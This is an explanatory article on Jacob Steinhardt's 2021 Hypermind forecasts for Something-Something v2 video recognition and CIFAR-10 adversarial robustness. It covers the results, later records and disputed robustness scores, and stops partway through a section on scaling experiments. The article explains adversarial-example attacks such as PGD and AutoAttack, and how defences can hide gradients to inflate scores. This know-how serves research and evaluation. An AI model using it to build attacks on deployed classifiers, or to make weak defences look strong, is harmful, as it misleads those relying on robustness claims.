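# Steinhardt's 2021 Hypermind forecasts for Something-Something v2 and CIFAR-10 adversarial robustness

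## The contest and what its two vision questions measured

In late summer 2021, forecasters predicted that by 30 June 2022 the best AI system would correctly name the action in 73.0% of the videos in the Something-Something v2 test, and would correctly classify 70.4% of the images in the CIFAR-10 test even when an attacker could tamper with them. The best result on the videos was higher than forecast, at 75.3%, and the best result on the images was lower, at 66.6%.

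Both predictions came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, and his research group commissioned on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. In his July 2022 review of the first year, *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt called the shortfall in robustness "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that machine learning capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. The two vision tests differ in much more than their subject, and the differences matter for that interpretation.

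### The contest

Forecasters predicted the state of the art (SOTA) on four benchmarks for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. SOTA means the best published score on a benchmark at a given date. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two benchmarks, Something-Something v2 and CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, covered vision. Two other questions were about the computing power that different countries and organisations use. The contest opened in August 2021 and closed at the end of September.

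Each forecaster entered a probability distribution over the possible scores, and Hypermind combined these into one. The combined distribution gives a point forecast, which is a single value that summarises the prediction, and a 90% credible interval, which is the range that the forecasters together gave a 90% chance of containing the outcome. A forecast can therefore be reasonable even if its point forecast is wrong, as long as the outcome falls where the forecasters had put a fair amount of probability.

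Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool across the four years, with larger payouts for later dates. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Steinhardt calculated that this averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per yearly question, and acknowledged that it may have been too little to motivate much effort.

Steinhardt explained that professional forecasters are typically paid under a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays people the most on average when they state what they really believe. Not every plausible formula does this. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance and states a probability q. If the payment is q dollars when the event happens and 1 − q dollars when it does not, the expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This grows with q, so the forecaster earns most by claiming to be certain. A quadratic rule, one of the simplest proper rules,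 pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − q² dollars if it does not. The expected payment is then 70 cents for stating 100%, 75 cents for stating 90%, and 79 cents, the maximum, for stating the true belief of 70%. Similarly, when a proper rule is applied to whole distributions, forecasters earn less on average if they draw the curve narrower or wider than their real uncertainty.

On some questions, Hypermind's interface capped the standard deviation of a forecast, so participants could not always enter the distribution they believed. Steinhardt acknowledged that the cap could have made the credible intervals too narrow, in which case a result outside them would have surprised the forecasters less than the intervals suggest. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's second review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), remembered the cap as a severe constraint on some predictions.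 The participant also suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had pulled less informed forecasters' predictions downward.

### Something-Something v2

Something-Something v2 (SSv2) is a collection of short videos of hands doing things with everyday objects. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) describes how the first version was made. Goyal and colleagues started from the labels, whereas the usual method was to gather existing footage and pay people to label it. They gave crowdworkers templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", and the workers picked the objects, filmed themselves acting out the template and typed in the objects' names. The 1,133 workers produced 108,499 clips, each two to six seconds long, in 174 classes.

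The second version keeps the 174 classes and roughly doubles the number of clips, to 220,847, according to *On the Effectiveness of Task Granularity for Transfer Learning* (Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues, 2018). A model assigns each clip to a class, and only its first guess counts. Random guessing would be right about 0.6% of the time.

In many older video datasets, a model could do well from one still image, since a green pitch is enough to suggest football. Goyal and colleagues used templates to get labels that depend on what happens to the object. For the same reason, they arranged most of the actions into groups whose members look nearly alike. One group contains "Putting something behind something" and a version in which the person only pretends to. Another separates poking an object so lightly that it hardly moves, poking it so that it moves slightly, and poking it so that it falls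 over. The platform encouraged workers to film several actions from a group with the same object, so that a model couldn't identify the action from the object alone. Some classes are the reverse of each other in time. For example, a clip of "Moving [something] from left to right", played backwards, shows a movement from right to left.

Mahdisoltani and colleagues found that a still image helps little in classifying the clips. A standard image network given only the middle frame of each clip named the right class about 13% of the time. Averaging the network's predictions over 48 frames, which ignores their order, raised this to only 17 or 18%. A recurrent network, which takes the frames in sequence and carries information from one to the next, reached about 30%, and a model with filters spanning several frames at once reached about 50%.

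Shuffling a clip's frames is a cleaner test than comparing these models, which differ in more than their access to time, because shuffling changes only the order of the frames. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) tested people on shuffled clips and found that their accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points for some groups of Something-Something classes. Neural networks show a similar dependence on frame order. *VidConv* (2022) found that reversing the frames clearly reduced accuracy on SSv2 but barely affected it on Kinetics, a large dataset of web videos. *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017) reports the same contrast between the first Something-Something dataset and UCF101, an older action dataset.

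A rising SSv2 score is thus fair evidence that models have become better at following movement. The score is less exact near the top of the scale because some labels overlap. Goyal and colleagues warned that, because of these ambiguities, plain accuracy understates how well a model performs.

### CIFAR-10 robust accuracy

CIFAR-10 is a much simpler dataset. Its images are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, and 10,000 of them form the test set. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and good models get nearly all of them right. The contest asked about a harder measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit.

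Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, which give the red, green and blue values of every pixel. The attacker may change each number by at most 8, or 8/255 of the range (about 3%), so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A person would still see the same object. The attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its weights. An altered image that causes the model to give a wrong answer is called an adversarial example.

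Ordinary training gives no protection against such an attacker. The model table that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the software for RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust accuracy, lists a network with standard training at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. This means that every test image the network classifies correctly can be changed, within the limit, so that the network misclassifies it.

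The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the model learns from images that are under attack during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds 8/255 in size

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, δ is the attacker's change to the image, E is the average over the data, and L is the loss, which is large when the network is wrong. In the inner part, the attacker chooses the permitted δ that maximizes the loss. In the outer part, the trainer chooses θ to keep the average of that maximized loss low.

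Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack begins at a random point within the limit around the original image and then repeats one step:

x ← clip( x + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L shows whether a small increase in each of the 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every number by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and clipping brings any number past the limit back to it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. They generated new attacks on the training images throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. Training against an attack with one large step takes less, but it did not work at this limit because the networks adapted to that attack and still had no defence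 against PGD.

Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed. Computing the true figure would mean checking every permitted change to every image, which is infeasible. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that this bound was often loose. They assembled a fixed set of four automatic attacks, AutoAttack, and ran it on 49 published models that did not use randomness. All but one of the models had lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The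 drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models, and one CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero.

The four attacks are combined because they fail in different circumstances. Two are refined forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses the standard cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident. A defence can cause this by accident if it multiplies all the network's output scores by a large constant, which changes none of the network's decisions but leaves the attack with no gradient to follow. The other PGD attack uses a loss built on a ratio of differences between scores, so multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't affect it. The remaining two are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the answer, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and needs no gradients.

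AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. On one defence that Croce and Hein tested, FAB did not change the classification of any image, while Square Attack, the most effective of the four, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. The four together reduced it to 18.50%, because other attacks succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed.

RobustBench ranks models on this basis. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explained that they run the attacks in sequence, each one only on the images that the model has classified correctly so far, and that they also list a lower figure if anyone finds a stronger attack. The contest's result of 66.6% matches an entry of 66.56% on this leaderboard. That model classifies 9,223 of the 10,000 test images correctly when they are unaltered. It still classifies 6,658 correctly after AutoAttack,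 and an additional attack that its developers ran lowers this to 6,656.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence. The first is models whose gradients are zero, for instance because the model first rounds its input coarsely, since PGD then has no direction to follow. The second is models with a random component. These can give different answers for the same image on different runs, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy, and their gradients are noisy. Noisy gradients can make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein had earlier averaged the gradient over 20 computations at each step, and the robust accuracy of one randomised defence fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. The third is models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Most defences of these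 kinds make adversarial examples harder for standard attacks to find but do not remove them.

The restrictions make scores comparable, but Croce and colleagues conceded that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard. They also favour adversarial training. Croce and Hein found that the most robust models all relied on some form of it, so forecasting the robustness record largely meant forecasting how much adversarial training would improve.

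### Robustness as a safety property

While the contest was still open, Steinhardt and three co-authors explained in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) why they treated robustness as a safety problem. Their research agenda had four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values) and systemic safety, which covers wider risks such as cyberattacks. They focused on problems that greater capability could make worse, or that seemed likely to become harder during the decade.

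Hendrycks and colleagues argue for adversarial robustness by pointing to systems that have opponents. If a neural network screens for intruders or malware, attackers have good reason to look for inputs that it gets wrong, and a high average score on ordinary inputs is little evidence that it will withstand them. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that defences were "struggling to keep pace with attacks". The network with 94.78% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy is an extreme example of the gap between ordinary and adversarial performance that concerned them.

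Most research on adversarial robustness dealt with small changes to pixel values, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not regard these as the whole problem and advised against focusing too heavily on any one simplification. Malware can get past a detector without resembling a harmless program to within 3%. Someone trying to get a copyrighted picture past a filter can rotate it, which changes the pixel values far more than the CIFAR-10 limit allows.

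## The forecasts for June 2022 and the results

Steinhardt published his review on 3 July 2022, three days after the first forecasts came due. The table shows the forecasts, the results, and the best score on each benchmark when the contest opened.

| Benchmark | Best score, August 2021 | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 69.6% (probable) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
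| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 66.6% | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |
| MMLU | 49.8% | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |

The starting score for video is that of Video Swin, the strongest pre-contest model compared in *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022).

In 2021, the best models misclassified about 30% of the videos in Something-Something v2 and 33% of the attacked images in CIFAR-10. The forecasts implied that both error rates would fall by about a ninth by June 2022. The error rate on videos fell by almost a fifth, while the rate on attacked images did not change.

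### The video result

The 75.3% came from VideoMAE, a transformer that Tong and colleagues released in March 2022. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, need a lot of training data, and SSv2 has only about 169,000 training clips. When Tong and colleagues trained a medium-sized transformer on the labelled clips alone, it reached 32.6%. Researchers usually made up for the shortage by first training the network on large labelled collections of images and other videos, which raised the score to 64.8%.

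Tong and colleagues first trained their network on the SSv2 clips without labels. They cut each clip into small blocks, hid most of them and trained the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a network can often fill a gap by copying from the frame before or after, which teaches it little about movement. To prevent this, they hid the same areas in every frame of a clip. With 75% of each clip hidden, the medium-sized network reached 67.3%, compared with 65.5% when the hidden blocks were scattered at random. Hiding 90% raised the score to 69.3%.

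At this point the method had roughly matched the 2021 record without any outside data. Longer training added a percentage point, and most of the remaining gain came from a network more than three times as large. Showing the larger network 32 frames per clip instead of 16 raised its score from 74.2% to 75.3%.

In *OmniMAE*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2022) reached the same 75.3% two weeks before the deadline. They trained one network to fill in the hidden parts of still images and videos, hiding as much as 95% of each video. Both teams adapted masked autoencoders, a method for still images published in November 2021, after the contest had closed. The forecasters could extrapolate from earlier scores but could not have known about this method.

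### The robustness result

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) set the record for robust accuracy at 66.56% in March 2021, several months before the contest opened. That was still the record on 30 June 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been exactly right. To reach 70.4%, a model would have had to withstand the attacks on 384 more of the 10,000 test images.

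Rebuffi and colleagues studied robust overfitting. During adversarial training, a model's robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, but on the test images it peaks and then falls. More varied training images help prevent this. One way to get them is CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Earlier researchers had found that such techniques did not improve robustness, but Rebuffi and colleagues showed that they do when the final model uses a running average of the network's weights during training.

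Their largest gains were for models that learn only from CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. CutMix and a million images from a generative model trained on the same data raised the best robust accuracy in this setting from 57.14% to 64.20%. The overall record came from models that also used 500,000 real images from a much larger collection. For these models, CutMix and a longer training run added only 0.7 points to the previous best of 65.87%.

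The forecast of 70.4% looks reasonable given the scores available in August 2021. On the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, the best score was 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in October 2020 and 66.56% in March 2021. The best score rose seven points in about two years, and continuing at that rate for another year gives roughly 70%. However, most of the rise came in a single step in October 2020, so the average yearly rate was a poor guide to any particular year.

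Robustness also improved during the forecast period among models trained without outside images. A model presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2021 reached 66.10%, compared with 64.58% for the best earlier model of that kind. This narrowed the gap to the overall record from two points to half a point, but it didn't affect the forecast's result, which depended only on the highest score overall.

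### How surprising the results were

Steinhardt found that the MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasts, outside the 90% credible intervals. The two vision results were also towards the tails, but they were inside the intervals, where the forecasters had placed meaningful probability.

If 90% intervals are well calibrated, about one result in ten falls outside them. With four independent questions, two or more results would fall outside only about 5% of the time. The MATH and MMLU results both did, which is reasonable evidence that the forecasters misjudged something. However, the same advances in language models drove both results, so they may count as only one surprise. The vision questions add nothing to this evidence, because both results were within the range the forecasters considered plausible.

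The robustness result also had much less room to fall short of its forecast than to exceed it. The forecast was 3.8 points above the existing record, and a record can't fall unless someone finds a stronger attack or an error in the original measurement, so the largest possible shortfall was 3.8 points. MATH could exceed its forecast by far more, and did. Comparing the sizes of the errors therefore makes the robustness forecast look more accurate than it was, since the result was the lowest possible. The forecasters had still allowed for that outcome.

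### Steinhardt's inference

Steinhardt wrote that progress was much faster than predicted on MATH and MMLU, somewhat faster on video and somewhat slower on robustness. He treated the first three benchmarks as measures of capabilities and robustness as a safety property. He tentatively concluded from this contrast that safety was lagging, and he hoped for more work on safety and alignment so that safety could keep pace.

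Only one of the four forecasts was for a safety property, so the pattern could easily arise by chance. If each result were equally likely to be above or below its forecast, independently of the others, three capability results above and one robustness result below would occur one time in 16. If the three capability results tend to move together, because the same growth in models and computing power raises all three, the chance is closer to one in four.

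Forecasts of AI progress are also sometimes wrong for reasons unrelated to safety. Open Philanthropy, which also funded Steinhardt's contest, analysed a larger tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. It found no sign that forecasters were biased towards predicting too much or too little progress across all the questions combined, although the result changed when it separated the questions by type. Some overestimates are normal in such a record, and one could easily be about a robustness benchmark.

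The large errors on MATH and MMLU make the contrast with robustness look stronger than it is. Owain Evans, an AI researcher who commented on the review, pointed out that very few models had been tried on MATH at the time of the forecasts. Scores on a new benchmark can rise quickly once researchers start working on it. Evans cited LAMBADA, a language test where the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Researchers had been competing on CIFAR-10 robustness since at least 2017, so most of the easy gains were probably gone. SSv2 is a fairer comparison because it was also several years old and its record started at a similar level. On these two benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 2.3 points in one direction and 3.8 in the other.

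Finally, each result depends on a single date. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day of the deadline, which Steinhardt understood to be a coincidence. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the result would have been much lower. For robustness, the record passed 70.4% in early 2023, so the forecasters' timing was off by well under a year.

These points don't show that Steinhardt was wrong. The robustness record stalled while the video record rose by almost six points, as one would expect if safety properties were lagging. But one stalled year on one benchmark is also quite likely if they weren't lagging.

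### Doubts about the forecasters

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters, rather than the pace of AI, explained the errors. The prizes were small, and the interface limited how wide a distribution could be. The best forecasters might not have taken part, or forecasters used to geopolitics might have been poor at questions about machine learning.

He replied that better-paid forecasters with better tools had been surprised too. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The group used software that allowed any probability distribution. The 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so it would presumably have been much further into the tail of a forecast for 2022.

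Steinhardt also cited Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part in the contest and published his predictions. The MATH result was even more of an outlier for Lifland than for the crowd. Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so the two checks may not be fully independent. Steinhardt added that the crowd had done better than he had, and probably better than the median machine learning researcher would have. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

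All of this evidence is about progress that was faster than expected, and nearly all of it is about MATH. Samotsvety made no forecast for the vision benchmarks, and the expectations Steinhardt recorded in 2021 were about mathematics and specialised knowledge. In his second review, *AI forecasting two years in*, he again singled out MATH and MMLU as the most notable benchmarks. His reply shows that the MATH result would have surprised almost anyone, but it doesn't show whether specialists would have predicted 70.4% for robustness.

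The limit on the width of distributions matters least for the vision questions, because those results were inside the crowd's intervals even with the limit. Wider intervals would have made them even less surprising. Lifland had complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU, and he later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without it. For MATH, he was 90% confident that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

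Low effort is a more serious problem for the robustness forecast. A forecaster with little time would probably have extended the recent trend, which gives about 70%. The suspected downward pull from displaying current scores doesn't help explain this error, since a stronger pull towards 66.6% would have made the forecast more accurate.

Limited knowledge of the field could also have caused the shortfall. Steinhardt later said that the Hypermind forecasters seemed weak on AI questions or "just weren't trying hard enough", though he repeated that strong forecasters who focused on AI had also been surprised. Someone who followed robustness research would have known that the big jump in October 2020 came in large part from using a larger network and averaging its weights during training, and that the latest result improved on it by only 0.7 points. But even a specialist would have faced mixed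 evidence, since Rebuffi and colleagues wrote that gains from new training techniques had slowed dramatically over the previous two years, yet reported in the same paper the largest gain in that period for models without outside data.

Lifland noted that forecasters discussed very little on the question pages, because the prize pool was fixed and helping others reduced their own winnings. He felt the questions mainly tested how well people could extend a trend and draw a distribution around it.

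Lifland predicted slower progress than the crowd on all four benchmarks. This was the right adjustment for robustness and the wrong one for video, MMLU and MATH. The direction of a single error therefore reveals little, because a forecaster who expects slow progress everywhere will look perceptive on any benchmark that stalls, even without particular insight into safety. Lifland came 70th out of 146 participants in the 2022 round as a whole. Looking back, he thought he had underestimated two things that have little bearing on robustness, namely how many easy improvements to language models remained after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and how quickly scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks.

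### How others used the result

Scott Alexander soon published a shorter and less cautious summary of the result on his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*. He wrote that AI was progressing faster than forecasters had expected and that safety was going slower, and added "Uh oh." His summary appears in *Jacob Steinhardt*, a page in an archive of the blog, which also includes Steinhardt's own short version, in which safety properties "may be behind schedule". Alexander left out the "may" and referred to safety in general instead of the robustness benchmark.

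The result came up again in 2024, in an online debate about *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted very rapid AI progress. One participant mentioned earlier forecasts that had been too optimistic about safety, and another asked for the source. A third traced the claim to an analysis of forecasts about AI risk, which called the Hypermind result "isolated, but illustrative" and relied on Steinhardt's 2022 review. The first participant confirmed that Steinhardt's review was the source. The third participant had found no other predictions about safety, so the general claim rested on the CIFAR-10 question alone.

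## The two benchmarks after June 2022

Steinhardt's second review, in 2023, scored the forecasts for MATH and MMLU but not those for video and robustness, although the robustness record had begun to rise again by then. He had registered his own predictions for MATH and MMLU a year earlier, and he compared them with those of Hypermind, the forecasting site Metaculus and a tournament that covered both benchmarks.

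Hypermind's forecasters had also predicted the vision scores for June 2023, 2024 and 2025. Steinhardt published those predictions as a chart without printed values, so the later vision results can't be compared with exact forecasts. They can still show whether the first year's contrast lasted.

### How the robustness record rose

In February 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues raised the record to 70.69% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, passing the 70.4% forecast a little over seven months after its deadline.

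A diffusion model is a network that creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Researchers train one on CIFAR-10, generate millions of new images with it and use these in adversarial training, because the 50,000 real images are too few to prevent robust overfitting. The gain in 2023 came mostly from better images. Wu, Song and colleagues list the earlier results and their training settings in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. The 2021 model that reached 66.1% without outside images was trained on 100 million generated images. Wang and colleagues used the same type and size of network and the same number of passes through the data, but only 50 million images, generated by a newer diffusion model called EDM. Robust accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points, and clean accuracy rose from 88.7% to 93.3%.

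In *Robust Principles*, published in August 2023, Peng, Xu and colleagues redesigned the network's architecture instead. They trained it on the same number of generated images and reached 71.07%, an improvement of 38 images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

The next large improvement came in April 2024 with *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how robustness depends on model size, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic ones. Their best model reached 73.71%. According to Wu and colleagues, it used 300 million distinct generated images instead of 50 million, and the images resembled real ones more closely on a standard statistical measure. The network was also somewhat larger and trained for 10,000 passes instead of 2,000. Because all of these changed together, the score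 doesn't show how much each contributed.

Wu and colleagues separated some of these factors. At the 2025 AAAI conference, they reported a robust accuracy of 74.97%, although one of their tables gives 74.94%. Earlier record holders had used wide residual networks, a kind of convolutional network. Wu and colleagues used transformers, which researchers had considered poorly suited to robust training on small datasets because they overfit easily.

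They trained their transformers on the images that Wang and colleagues generated. With 2,000 passes, a transformer a third the size of Wang's network scored 71.31%, against 70.69% for Wang's, and a larger transformer scored 72.17%. Training the larger one for 10,000 passes raised its score to about 75%. The longer training added 2.8 points, almost twice as much as the new architecture and the larger size together.

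These results depended heavily on synthetic images. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller transformer only on real CIFAR-10 images, its robust accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 73.8% when they used a mixture of 90% generated and 10% real images. They measured both figures with a 40-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so they are not comparable with the records. The 17-point difference is still far larger than any gain from a change of architecture.

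*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations of images as a training signal, alongside the images the model generates. The method improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets.

### How the video record levelled off

Two models passed VideoMAE's 75.3% on SSv2 in December 2022. InternVideo, which was trained both to fill in hidden parts of videos and to match videos to written descriptions, reached 77.2%. Masked Video Distillation reached 77.3%. Its developers first trained networks to reconstruct hidden parts of images and videos, much as Tong and colleagues had. They then trained a new network to predict those networks' internal features for the hidden areas instead of the raw pixels.

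Much larger training efforts then changed the score by no more than a fraction of a point. VideoMAE V2, published in 2023, had a billion parameters, was trained on more than a million unlabelled clips, and reached 77.0%. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, was trained on over a million hours of internet video and reached 77.3%.

The V-JEPA 2 result somewhat understates progress. Earlier teams fine-tuned their whole network on the labelled SSv2 clips, whereas Meta's researchers left theirs unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Matching the older score this way suggests that the network had learned more about movement in general.

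### Comparing the two records

The table gives the best published score on each date. It omits robustness claims that stronger attacks undermined or that RobustBench's rules exclude.

| Date | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 66.6% | 69.6% (probable) |
| 30 June 2022 | 66.6% | 75.3% |
| 30 June 2023 | 70.7% | about 77% |
| 30 June 2024 | 73.7% | about 77% |
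| 30 June 2025 | 75.0% | about 77% |

Robustness rose by about eight points between June 2022 and June 2025, while video rose by about two. The rise in robustness was seven points if only models on RobustBench count, because RobustBench does not list the transformer and its top entry is still the 73.71% model.

Over the whole period from August 2021, the two benchmarks advanced by nearly the same amount, but most of the video gain came in the first year and all of the robustness gain came later. In the twelve months to June 2023, robustness rose by four points and video by two, the reverse of the contrast in Steinhardt's first review. Both gains were small compared with those in language models over the same twelve months, when MATH rose from 50.3% to 69.6% and MMLU from 67.5% to 86.4%.

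A percentage point of accuracy is usually harder to gain when fewer errors remain, so comparing raw points can mislead. Comparing relative reductions in error partly corrects for this, and robustness still improved more by that measure after June 2022. By June 2025, the error rate on CIFAR-10 under attack had fallen by a quarter, from 33.4% to 25.0%, while the error rate on Something-Something v2 had fallen by about a twelfth, from 24.7% to roughly 22.7%. From August 2021 to June 2025, both error rates fell by about a quarter.

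This calculation assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which is doubtful for SSv2 because some of its labels overlap. If ambiguous labels limited even a perfect model to 85%, the best model would have been 9.7 points below the limit in June 2022 and about 7.7 points below it in 2025, so about a fifth of the gap would have closed. That is close to the rate for robustness on RobustBench's list. The true limit is unknown and 85% is only an illustration, but a modest amount of label noise could account for much of the apparent difference.

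Wrong labels are a smaller problem for CIFAR-10, at least on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of the test images correctly, while the ten most robust models average 93.7%. An image that a model gets wrong without any attack also counts as an error under attack. The 73.71% model misclassifies 6.3% of the unaltered images, which accounts for almost a quarter of its errors under attack. Improving robust accuracy further is therefore partly a matter of recovering the ordinary accuracy that models lose through adversarial training.

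A score can also level off because researchers lose interest in a benchmark. Meta's researchers, for example, did not tune the whole V-JEPA 2 network for SSv2. For robustness, Bunzel counted 98 models in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking in mid-2026, and the newest dated from 2024. Research continued, including the AAAI transformer and the work on diffusion models, but new results were no longer reaching the leaderboard. Flat RobustBench scores after 2024 are therefore weak evidence that robustness stopped improving.

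### Disputed robustness scores

The choice of which results to count affects the robustness record much more than the video record, because a robustness score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it.

The largest disagreement concerns the first forecast. The leaderboard *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, on the site HyperAI, lists a robust accuracy of 82.6% under AutoAttack for a model from a December 2021 paper. The model uses "stochastic local winner-takes-all" layers, in which units compete in small groups and a random draw determines which unit in each group passes on its signal. If that score had counted, robust accuracy would have beaten the June 2022 forecast by twelve points, and Steinhardt would not have had a shortfall to explain.

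RobustBench's rule against random components excludes the model. Croce and Hein had halved the score of another randomised defence with a better attack. This model would not necessarily fail in the same way, but a score 16 points above the accepted record of the time is reason for caution. HyperAI is also a poor guide to the record in general, because its list has only five models and none of the record holders from 2023 or 2024.

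In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Ensemble everything everywhere* about 72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training, and about 78% with it. Their classifier processes an image at several resolutions at once and combines predictions from its intermediate layers with those from its final layer. The idea is that an alteration designed to fool the final layer often leaves the intermediate layers' predictions intact. The 72% was below the record but would have been remarkable, because every leading defence relied on adversarial training.

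Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions hid the gradients that attacks need. When they designed an attack to get around this, the defence kept only a small fraction of its reported robustness on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack had not revealed the weakness because nobody had adapted it to this defence.

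A less dramatic case affects the top of RobustBench itself. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reported a record of 75.28% without training a new model. They took the 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues and inserted a simple operation before each of its activation functions, the steps that determine how strongly a unit responds. For an internal value a, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images, the operation is:

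output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and output = a otherwise

Values near their mean are replaced by the mean, and α sets the width of that range. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small deviations from the mean carry little information about the image but give an attacker something to exploit. They tried different values of α and kept the one that gave the most robustness while barely changing clean accuracy.

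Croce and colleagues now list this model at 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network it started from. They also list the network of Peng and colleagues at 71.07% in its original form and 68.94% with the operation added. The figures with the operation are probably lower because someone found a stronger attack than AutoAttack.

AutoAttack might have overestimated the operation because of how it is designed. Where the output is fixed at the mean, a small change in the input has no effect, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues mention this as an obstacle to training a network with the operation in place, and it also hinders gradient-based attacks. The revised figures remove the evidence that the operation makes networks more robust, but they don't prove that it makes them less robust, because the original networks may not have faced the same stronger attack.

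Even in 2026, researchers gave different figures for the best model. *Auto-ART*, an April paper on automated robustness testing, describes the 70.69% model from 2023 as state of the art. Bunzel, writing in July, names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%. Bunzel ranks models by their AutoAttack scores, which would explain why the ranking omits the lower figure for MeanSparse. The record on RobustBench's list, which takes stronger attacks into account, is 73.71%.

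## Experiments on why robustness rises slowly

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may rise slowly because the problem is hard, because the benchmark requires something no model can do, or because researchers have put too little work and computing power into it. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the record of 73.71% in 2024, ran the most detailed experiments on the question.

### Scaling up adversarial training

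Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on seven synthetic datasets. They measured each dataset's quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. An FID of 0 means no measurable difference, and the datasets' FIDs ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. The team trained each network on 5 million to 100 million images and used almost every image only once. In total, they trained more than 230 combinations of network and dataset.

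They then fitted a formula for the loss L, which combines a network's performance on attacked and unaltered test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss that comes from the network's limited size, and the second is the loss that comes from limited data. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the images:

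B′ = B(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + FID)^ε

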